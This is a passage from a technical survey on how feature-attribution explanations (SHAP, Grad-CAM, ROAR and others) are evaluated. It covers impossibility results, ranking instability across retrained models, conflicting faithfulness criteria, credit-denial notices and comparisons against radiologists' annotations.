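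A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the feature will raise the output, and the output may depend on a feature whose score is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues found a study of cancer trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival result.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both properties in the theorem, but their scores do not support the inference to the model's local behaviour. Later work sometimes overstates this result. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem also applies only when the attribution is the only information available. Anyone who can run the model can change the feature and observe the output. For small enough changes, the gradient alone gives the right answer.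 For larger ones, repeated queries work but can require many evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of cases in which a smooth model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

The guarantee covers the least favourable model, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks avoid the awkward cases. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure how the output responded. They tested whether attributions could predict the direction of the response and identify the features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad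 and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

Part of the failure on direction probably comes from how the test used the scores. It treated a high score as a sign that raising the feature raises the output. But in a linear model with coefficient $\beta_j$, the SHAP score is $\beta_j$ times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If $\beta_j$ is positive, every below-average value gets a negative score and the test gets the direction wrong, even though dividing the score by that difference would recover $\beta_j$ exactly. The results for Integrated Gradients fit this explanation. Baselines set to each feature's minimum generally did better than baselines set to the average, and with a minimum baseline the sign of the score always matches the sign of the average slope. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that people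 do read the scores as a guide to direction, so the experiment is a fair test of common practice, but it is a weaker test of how much information the scores contain.

### A linear model's coefficients as the reference answer

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because the class is too restricted to contain pairs like $f_A$ and $f_B$. Linear models seem to be the one case where ground truth is easy to find, and many researchers use the coefficients. According to Rawal and colleagues, OpenXAI, a widely used benchmark for explanation methods, does this. It compares each explanation with the coefficients using measures based on top features, ranks and signs, like those Krishna and colleagues used to compare explanations with each other.

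Rawal and colleagues object that every local explanation is then scored against one fixed vector, whatever the input. They want an evaluation to allow explanations to differ between cases and between models, and they argue that the OpenXAI scores allow neither.

The two-weight model from the start of this report, $f = 0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$, shows where the complaint about inputs is right. The coefficients rank $x_1$ first at every input. With a zero baseline, SHAP gives $(0.7, 0.3)$ at the input $(1, 1)$, which matches that ranking and passes the test. At the earlier input, $(1, 4)$, it gives $(0.7, 1.2)$, which ranks $x_2$ first and fails. Both SHAP results are correct by SHAP's own definition.

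A fixed vector of coefficients is the correct reference for the gradient, but not for methods that measure contributions relative to a baseline. For those methods, the reference should be $\beta_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which changes from one input to the next and requires a choice of baseline $x'$. A benchmark that scores both kinds of method against the coefficients favours gradients over SHAP because of how it defines importance.

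The complaint about models has a different cause. Rawal and colleagues note that an explanation that ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$, with both scores positive, gets full marks for models with coefficients $(0.7, 0.3)$, $(0.99, 0.01)$, $(0.99, 0.98)$ and $(0.02, 0.01)$. They call it absurd that an explanation should be rated equally good for such different models.

The problem comes from the scores, not the coefficients. The reference vector changes from model to model, but scores based on ranks and signs ignore the sizes of its entries. If we sum the absolute errors instead, the explanation $(0.7, 0.3)$ has an error of 0 for the first model, 0.58 for the second, and 0.97 for each of the other two. However, this sum penalises a method for using a different scale. Researchers would first have to convert the explanations to a common scale, which means deciding again what the numbers represent. Measuring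 the sizes also doesn't address the objection that every input has the same reference.

Rawal and colleagues conclude that evaluation should do without reference explanations, as AXE does.

### One ranking for every retrained model

A model that we know completely is still only one of many that the same training procedure could have produced. If two features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with each other, retraining with a different random seed can reverse their order of importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can avoid the problem entirely. They rank features by their importance to a model as a whole, such as the average absolute SHAP value over a dataset, and consider three requirements:

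- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the higher attribution in that model.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to a total.

The proof starts from what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. For any two features in a collinear group, the first has the higher attribution in some model in the class, and the second has the higher attribution in another. Suppose the features are income and debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking has to keep that order for every model, including one in which debt-to-income ratio has the higher attribution. The ranking is not faithful to that model, so a ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete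 at once.

The contradiction follows almost immediately from the Rashomon property, so the practical question is how often the property holds. Caraker and colleagues derive it for features that are interchangeable in the data, provided the training procedure is not built to favor one over another. They also report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

Correlation alone is not enough to make the importance ranking of two features unstable. In 50 models trained on a dataset of breast tumours, the worst perimeter and the worst area had a correlation of 0.98. Their order of importance differed in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2%. Some of the instability came from evaluating each model on its own test set. When all the models shared one test set, the number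 of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

The theorem takes each model's attributions as given, so it does not make the ranking for a single model ambiguous. An auditor who cares only about the deployed model can give up stability and use that model's own ranking. The conflict arises for people who want a ranking to describe the data or the training procedure in general.

For interchangeable features, Caraker and colleagues suggest giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different seeds and averages the SHAP importance of each feature. Interchangeable features get nearly equal averages, so the analyst reports a tie. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the rate of reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%.

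Convergence was much slower for the tumour measurements. The reversal rate for perimeter and area was 45% with single models and still 30% with averages of 25 models. It reached zero with averages of 50, but the researchers had only 50 models, so they could compute only one such average. By their formula, reducing the rate for this pair to 5% would take about 120 models.

Because DASH averages across models, it may also report a tie between income and the debt ratio when the deployed model relies on income and hardly uses the debt ratio. The tie reasonably summarizes the models the bank might have trained, but it misdescribes the one that made the decision. Caraker and colleagues accept this limit and advise anyone debugging a deployed model to report that model's own SHAP values too, with a warning about instability.

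### Faithfulness as three choices

Even with one model, one input and one baseline, researchers still have to decide what makes an explanation faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break existing tests into three choices and write them as a single formula, the faithfulness functional:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

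Here $e$ is the explanation of the prediction at $x$, and $s$ is the model's score for that prediction. The distribution $\nu$ determines the comparisons $\omega$, which are the altered inputs to run the model on. The rule $\ell$ rates each response by what the tester counts as a good result. The aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines these ratings into one number, usually their mean.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in this form and compared three of them closely. Infidelity measures the squared difference between the change in output that the attribution predicts and the actual change when the input is altered. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the top features are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those features are removed. Low values are good for infidelity and sufficiency, but high values are good for comprehensiveness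 because removing important features should lower the output.

The maximum shows how two of these can conflict. At $(1,1)$, $x_1$ alone keeps the output at 1, so an explanation that contains only $x_1$ is perfectly sufficient. But removing $x_1$ also leaves the output at 1, so the same explanation has the worst possible comprehensiveness for this model.

To prove that the criteria can reverse a ranking, Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four on-off features. With all four on, the output is 20. Switching off one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. With only features 1 and 2 on, the output is 1; with only 2 and 3, it is 7; with only 3 and 4, it is 6; and with only 1 and 4, it is 5. Turning a feature on never lowers the output. They then scored three explanations on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, using the top two features of each, and on infidelity, using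 single-feature removals.

| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| $(2, 4, 3, 1)$ | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| $(2, 1, 4, 3)$ | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation ranks first on each criterion. The explanation with zero infidelity ranks last on the other two criteria. Feature 1 matters most when the other three features are on, but features 1 and 2 by themselves produce almost none of the output.

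Every number in the example is exact, so the disagreement does not come from noise or poor estimates. Shanklin and colleagues argue that it is not enough to require an explanation to be faithful, meaning accurate about the model, because a list of scores does not specify what is being claimed. A reader can take the scores as a forecast of how the output will change, an order of importance, or a way to select the features that matter. Each reading calls for a different test, and the intended use has to determine which reading is appropriate.

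Their argument covers tests that keep the model fixed and vary its inputs. Such a test can still measure badly the quantity it is meant to measure, for example by running the model on out-of-distribution inputs, so the argument does not imply that all these tests are equally good.

### The reasons on a credit-denial notice

Shanklin and colleagues try this approach on a case where the law gives the explanation a purpose. A US lender that denies credit must send the applicant a notice giving the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. Legislators wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

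These rules are a problem for averaging over retrained models. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender using DASH could list income and the debt ratio jointly as the main risk factors, so the notice would no longer depend on the random seed. But if the model used to deny the application hardly used the debt ratio, the notice would list a factor that was not a principal reason for that decision.

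Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that explains the deployed model. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. Shapley values divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors, and the notice names those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to one setting of their functional. In that setting, the comparisons replace groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, and the procedure favours notices that name factors whose replacement goes along with large falls in predicted risk.

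The purpose of the notice helps determine the baseline. The applicant needs to know why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The bank's researchers allow this but illustrate their method with a stronger profile, set at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. Suppose an applicant has eight years of credit history, which is typical of people who are only just approved, and the stronger profile has twenty. Credit history contributes nothing to the denial when the applicant is compared with the borderline reference, but it could appear among the main reasons when the applicant is compared with the stronger profile.

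The official interpretation gives this choice some support but does not require it. One of its two example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other with all applicants.

Knowing the purpose helps less in deciding how to treat factors that interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, the scale on which the procedure measures risk, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had a wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the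 applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it fails when either factor is enough to trigger the penalty. These are the minimum and maximum from the start of the section:

| When the penalty of 4 applies | Shapley value of each factor | Fall in log-odds from correcting one | Fall in log-odds from correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
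| Only if both factors are bad | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| If either factor is bad | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The rules do not specify how to divide a joint effect, and a lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. A notice naming both factors would therefore read the same in either case, even though one applicant would need to correct only one factor and the other would need to correct both.

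## Human annotations as the reference answer

Many researchers avoid these choices by using existing human annotations as the reference. Photo collections often come with boxes that people drew around each object, and medical datasets with outlines (masks) that radiologists drew around each tumour. In some text datasets, annotators highlighted the passages (rationales) that justify each label. An attribution method does well if the features it scores highest fall inside the marked region. The comparison works on real data and needs no further runs of the model.

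### Scoring a map against a box

Suppose an attribution gives each pixel $p$ a score $a_p \ge 0$, and $R$ is the region that a person marked. Three scores are common:

- The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies in $R$. The result for a dataset is the percentage of hits.
- The energy-based pointing game measures the share of the total attribution that lies in $R$, which is $\sum_{p \in R} a_p \,/\, \sum_p a_p$.
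- Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a region $T$ by keeping the pixels above a threshold, such as half the maximum. It then divides the area that $T$ and $R$ share by the area that they cover together, $|T \cap R| \,/\, |T \cup R|$.

For example, suppose a scan is divided into 16 patches and a tumour covers four of them. Two attribution maps each give a nonzero score to only one patch outside the tumour.

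| | Scores in the tumour | Score outside | Pointing game | Energy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 6, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | Hit | 8/10 = 0.80 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Map B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | Miss | 12/16 = 0.75 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

At a threshold of half the maximum, map A keeps only the patch that scored 6, while map B keeps all five of its non-zero patches. Map A therefore does better on two of the scores and much worse on the third.

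The ranking of methods also depends on the metric when the images are real photographs. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) compared its new method with eight others on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with boxes around everyday objects. All nine are related to Grad-CAM, a popular method that combines a network's internal feature maps into a coarse heatmap and enlarges it to the size of the image. The new method put its peak inside the box in 94.7% of images, against 88.2% for an older variant called Grad-CAM++, but its overlap with the box (IoU) was 26.1%, against 42.8%. The boxes covered 44% of the image on average, so a diffuse map overlapped them better than a concentrated one. In *READ* (2026), a study of video classifiers that uses boxes around hands and objects in 300 clips, one method came first on pointing and overlap, and another came first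 on energy.

Energy also depends on the size of the region. A map that gives every pixel the same score gets an energy of 0.44 when the box covers 44% of the image, but 0.03 when a tumour covers 3%. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore also report lift, which is the energy divided by the region's share of the image. A uniform map has a lift of 1, and maps A and B have lifts of 3.2 and 3.0.

### Heatmaps and tumour outlines

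An influential 2022 comparison on chest X-rays tested seven widely used attribution methods and found that they located disease less well than human clinicians did, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. This is a good reason not to use the heatmaps to find disease, but it doesn't show whether the heatmaps misrepresented what the network used or the network was using other parts of the X-ray.

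Newer work has the same ambiguity. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also trained a network to recognise three types of brain tumour on MRI scans, with 97.9% accuracy. They compared heatmaps with tumour outlines on 859 scans. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the tumour in only 19.9% of these scans, and the best method's peak did so in 43.3%.

Some of these misses come from the heatmap's coarse grid rather than from what the network used. Grad-CAM's heatmap had 8 × 8 cells, and the average pituitary tumour covered 0.9 of a cell, so the peak could rarely land inside the tumour. It did so in 1.3% of pituitary scans. Gliomas and meningiomas cover similar areas, but the best method had a median lift of 4.20 on meningiomas and 1.73 on gliomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the network may recognise gliomas partly from swelling and displaced tissue around the tumour, which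 the outline leaves out. If they are right, a map can score low on gliomas even when it correctly shows what the network used.

Researchers still present agreement with outlines as evidence that a model is sound. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a mean IoU of 0.72 and a pointing score of 0.91 for Grad-CAM against radiologists' outlines on 912 images. Three radiologists also read the scans without the heatmaps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Some of the gain may come from seeing the scans twice. Even if the gain is real, it shows only that the heatmaps are useful to radiologists, and Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary explainer illustrated that an explanation can be useful even when it has nothing to do with the model.

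### Highlighted passages in text

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), the best-known benchmark of this kind for text, collects seven datasets with human rationales, for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether a source supports a claim. It measures agreement between annotators on six of them, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.62 to 0.85 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

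Annotators often stop once they have marked enough text to justify the label. A method that highlights another sentence that supports the label equally well then loses points for it, so DeYoung and colleagues paid for exhaustive annotations on part of the test data.

They scored agreement with the annotators using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked one. They also measured comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's output when the top-ranked words are removed. The methods included attention, which uses the weights a network assigns to words when it combines them. For each dataset, all the methods explained the same model.

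| Dataset | Measure (higher is better) | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Agreement with people | **0.417** | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| | Comprehensiveness | 0.129 | 0.142 | **0.187** | 0.058 |
| Reading comprehension | Agreement with people | **0.244** | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| | Comprehensiveness | 0.036 | 0.077 | **0.213** | 0.029 |
| Common-sense questions | Agreement with people | **0.606** | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
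| | Comprehensiveness | 0.080 | 0.124 | **0.223** | 0.072 |

On these three datasets, the two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. On the common-sense questions, LIME agreed with people less than random scores did, yet removing its top words lowered the output about three times as much as removing random ones. In two of the other four datasets, though, LIME led on both measures. Removing words is an imperfect test of faithfulness, so the table does not prove that LIME was right. But on all three datasets, someone choosing a method by its agreement with people would have picked attention, which had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods.

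ERASER reported agreement with human rationales separately from faithfulness, and careful studies still do. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech detection, calls this agreement plausibility and uses other measures for faithfulness. It also records how many annotators marked each word instead of merging their annotations into a single answer.

### How a faithful map fails the test

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) describes a tumour classifier that learns to detect a small cross, because every X-ray with a tumour has one at the bottom. Suppose the cross occupies one patch outside the tumour in the 16-patch scan. An attribution that puts all its weight on that patch is faithful, but it misses in the pointing game and scores 0 on energy and IoU. Spreading the weight evenly over the four tumour patches would be unfaithful, yet it would give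 a perfect result on all three metrics. So would a program that copied the radiologist's outline without running the classifier.

This matters most when a developer uses attributions to look for shortcuts, because the methods that would expose the cross rank last and the developer discards them.

Real datasets contain such shortcuts too. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified tumours with high accuracy using no information about the tumours themselves. They suggest that the bias arose when radiologists chose which slice of each brain scan to include. Pituitary tumours, for example, grow at the base of the brain, so a slice from that level is a strong clue to the tumour type.

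*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) uses the same dataset of 3,064 slices from 233 patients. The paper's network classified 94.9% of pituitary tumours correctly, but Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the tumour in only 7.1% of cases. It is impossible to tell from the outlines whether the network used the surrounding anatomy or Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong region for a network that did use the tumour.

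Akter and colleagues then retrained the network with an extra objective that rewards consistent heatmaps, so that flipping an image should flip its heatmap. Across all tumour types, the pointing score rose from 27.2% to 36.0%, and the share of attribution inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. These gains came without clear evidence that the explanations had become more faithful. On three tests that measure how the output changes when the image is altered, one result improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. A modest gain in faithfulness is still possible, because the study used a single random seed and the changes in those tests were small compared with the variation between groups of patients.

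Human annotations can also penalize a faithful attribution when the model is wrong. In one of the ERASER datasets, annotators saw pairs of sentences and marked the words that showed whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. If the correct answer was "neither", the rules allowed them to mark words only in the second sentence. If a model wrongly answers "contradiction" for such a pair because of a word in the first sentence, a faithful attribution highlights that word, and the benchmark counts it as an error.

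An annotation also stays the same whichever question a user asks about a prediction. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out that a user may ask why a network classified an image as a dog, or why it chose husky and not shih-tzu. Answering the second question requires details such as the fur pattern or the blue eyes. A box around the whole animal is the reference for both questions, so a map that correctly highlights only the eyes gets a low IoU.

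### When annotations can test faithfulness

Annotations are still useful because they measure plausibility directly, which is sometimes what a user needs. A radiologist who wants a heatmap to direct attention to possible tumours has good reason to choose the method that agrees best with other radiologists' outlines. It is a mistake, however, to report agreement with annotations as a measure of faithfulness.

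Annotations can also test faithfulness if researchers have separately established that the model relies on the marked region. Domeniconi and colleagues try to meet this condition with artificial images, in which the class is the shape of a figure pasted onto a busy background. All the classes use the same set of backgrounds, so the background doesn't help predict the class. The networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly, even though the backgrounds in those images did not appear in training. Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that any attribution to the background is an error.

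That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the background could still act as a suppressor variable. For example, a network might use it to judge the lighting and correct the figure's colours. High accuracy on new backgrounds rules out a shortcut but not this kind of use. A more direct check is to swap the background while keeping the figure, then do the reverse. If the output hardly changes in the first case but does in the second, the network relies on the figure. Researchers would need to run this check on the images they use for scoring, because a network that generally relies on the figure may still use the background in a few of them.

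Even then, the choice of score matters, because the check shows only that the important pixels are somewhere inside the outline. The network may use just part of the outlined area, such as the corners of a triangle. Attribution outside the outline is then a mistake, but a correct map may leave part of the inside blank. The pointing game and the energy score do not penalise such blanks, whereas IoU penalises every pixel of the figure that the map leaves out. A fair comparison also needs figures larger than a cell of the coarsest heatmap, or it will measure resolution, as it did with the pituitary tumours.

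Ordinary photographs and scans rarely meet these conditions. Many birds appear mostly against trees or sky, so the background outside a bird's outline can also help a network identify the species. Researchers could paste the birds onto random backgrounds, but a network trained on the original photographs might then respond to the odd look of the composites. Training on the composites would avoid that, but the explanations would then be of a different network. In the brain tumour dataset, Wallis and Buvat showed that the region outside the tumour is enough for high accuracy, so a radiologist's outline of the tumour cannot serve as ground truth for a network until someone has shown that the network ignores the rest of the scan.

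## Scoring attributions on real inputs without a reference answer

Many evaluations use no reference answer. Researchers instead change the features that an attribution ranks highly and measure how the model's output changes. This works for any model they can run, and it checks the attribution against the model's behavior rather than an expert's opinion of the image. Its weakness is that the altered inputs are often out-of-distribution.

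### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test replaces the features of the original input with a baseline value one at a time, from the highest attribution score to the lowest. After each replacement, the tester records the model's output for the class of interest, usually the class it predicted for the original input. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall early. An insertion test starts with an input made only of baseline values and restores the original features in the same order, so the output should rise early if the ranking is faithful.

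Each test produces a curve, and the score is the area under it. If $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ of the $d$ steps, the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{f(x^{(k-1)}) + f(x^{(k)})}{2}.$$

A low area is good for deletion, and a high area is good for insertion.

Suppose a scan has four patches and a network gives it a tumour probability of 0.9. Ranking A puts the most important patch first, and ranking B is the same list backwards.

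| Patches replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Ranking B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.675 |

Ranking A does better on the deletion test. The table also gives the insertion scores, because restoring patches in A's order produces the same images as deleting them in B's order. A's insertion score is therefore 0.675 and B's is 0.30. Deletion removes the top patches from an intact image, while insertion adds them to a blank one, so the two tests differ in the same way as comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

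Now suppose that the training data contained no black squares, and that the network's output drops to 0.1 as soon as one covers any patch. Both rankings then produce the curve 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, with an area of 0.20. Both score better than A did before, but we can no longer tell from the scores which ranking is right.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) explained a network that uses MRI scans to classify a breast as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. Two filled the patch with a black or white far outside the scans' intensity range, and a third used the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, relies on the network being a transformer, which combines information from different patches by giving each one a weight. Masking leaves the patch out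 of that calculation, so no artificial colour enters the image.

| Deletion area (lower is better) | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random ranking scored 0.355. These values are all near one third, the average a three-class network would produce if its output no longer depended on the scan. With attention masking, the random ranking was clearly worse than the two best methods.

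Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of the methods depends on how patches are removed. The differences for the top two are well within the margin of error, so the stronger finding is that black patches almost erased the gap between good methods and guessing. They recommend attention masking, although a network trained on complete scans may still respond oddly when patches are missing.

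They also found that part of a method's advantage can come from being class-specific. Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each class, while plain attention produces one map for all of them. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of plain attention from the last layer. Comparing the original Grad-CAM with plain attention would therefore have partly measured which method had information about the class.

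### Why the output falls

Researchers often explain the fall in output as partly due to lost information and partly due to the unfamiliarity of the altered input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that nobody can separate the two for a single trained model. The output fell because the tester replaced the features. Asking what it would have been if such inputs were familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

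Their own objection to out-of-distribution inputs is different. People expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in the data, the output depends heavily on things nobody meant to explain, such as the network's random initial weights. Hase and colleagues imagine a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, an attribution method replaces the word with a placeholder for missing text and compares the two outputs. The placeholder never appeared in the training data, so the data did not determine the model's output for it, yet every attribution for this model depends on that output. Scores that evaluate attributions have the same problem.

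To address this, they also train the model on a second copy of each text, with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged, so that the altered inputs resemble its training data. Over six datasets, this lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

Training on texts with missing words also changed the evaluation scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words for each text and kept the set with the best comprehensiveness. The average score was 55.8 for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained this way. High scores were easier to reach for the ordinary models because removing words could push their confidence to an extreme. An auditor who receives a finished model cannot use this remedy because it requires training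 a different model.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, had already tried to solve the problem by retraining after the removal. Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, those with the highest scores, with the average colour.
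3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat this for shares from 10% to 90%, with five training runs for each.

Lower accuracy after retraining indicates a better attribution method. Retraining is needed because the original network can lose accuracy even when the remaining pixels still hold most of the information. On ImageNet, replacing 90% of the pixels at random cut the original network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%.

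Hooker and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, of which four are informative:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Here $z$ is the signal, and the vector $a$ is non-zero only for the first four features. The disturbance $\eta$ affects all 16 features in the proportions given by $d$, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise for each feature. They fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as though those 12 had been important, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone.

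Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, but whether it is one depends on what the ranking should describe. The 12 uninformative features share the disturbance $\eta$ with the informative ones, so the linear model can use them as suppressor variables to cancel it. Removing them from the original model ruins the cancellation, and the resulting fall in accuracy shows that the model depends on them. The retrained model cancels $\eta$ another way, using only the four informative features. ROAR's result is therefore correct about the data but wrong about the model that the attribution was supposed to explain.

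Redundant features cause a similar problem. If two features carry the same information, removing one does not change a retrained network's accuracy, even if the original network used only that one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as the share of removed features grows.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" applied ROAR to ImageNet and to collections of bird and food photographs. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient, all did worse than a random ranking and no better than an edge filter that ignores the network. SmoothGrad did no better than random either. Two of its variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

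These results are now mainly of historical interest, because later work found several ways ROAR can underrate a method or favour one for the wrong reason.

### What the mask reveals

The new network in ROAR receives the grey areas as well as the surviving pixels, and the grey areas can contain information about the class. Suppose an attribution method always highlights the top left of a cat picture and the bottom right of a dog picture. After ROAR replaces those areas with grey, the new network can classify the animals perfectly by the position of the grey patch. Its accuracy stays high, so the method gets a bad score even if it highlighted every pixel that showed the animal.

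Rong and co-workers analysed this leak and proposed a repair called ROAD, for "remove and debias", as Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*. ROAD fills each removed pixel by interpolating from its neighbours and adding a little noise. The filled area blends into the picture, so a network can no longer easily tell where the mask was. The repair relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it is confined to images and doesn't suit data such as patient records, whose columns have no neighbours in this sense.

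Another objection, from Park and colleagues, is that both tests either leave a pixel intact or remove it, and a single intact pixel may be enough to separate two classes. In one example, two images differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. One attribution gives these pixels the scores $(1, 2, 0)$ and another gives them $(2, 1, 0)$. Accuracy falls only after both of the first two pixels are removed, so the attributions look equally good, although only the first reflects the sizes of the differences. Park and colleagues instead shift the whole image against the direction of the attribution and use an image generator to make the result look natural again. The generator's own errors can then affect the score.

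### Better scores from blurred maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, raise an objection that applies to both ROAR and ROAD. They start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Blurring an attribution map without using the model or the image therefore cannot add information about the model, yet the blurred map can get a better ROAR score.

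The proof uses an image with two pixels, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is $Y = X_1$. A correct attribution ranks the pixel the model relies on first, and ROAR removes that pixel. If the model relies on $X_2$, $X_1$ stays in place, and a retrained network can predict the label perfectly. If every attribution is replaced with a fixed map that ranks $X_1$ first, ROAR always removes $X_1$, and the retrained network does no better than chance. The fixed map therefore gets the better score, although it contains no information about the model.

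The truthful map scores lower here because it describes a model that relies on the wrong pixel. ROAR gives higher scores to maps that find the pixels that predict the label, so an accurate map of a bad model can score poorly.

Song and colleagues then tested blurring on three image datasets, with nine kinds of map and three removal levels, which gave 81 comparisons. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78, though many differences were small. Blurring can reduce the noise in a map, as averaging repeated measurements does, and put the pixels in a better order without adding information. The inequality alone therefore does not make these results suspicious.

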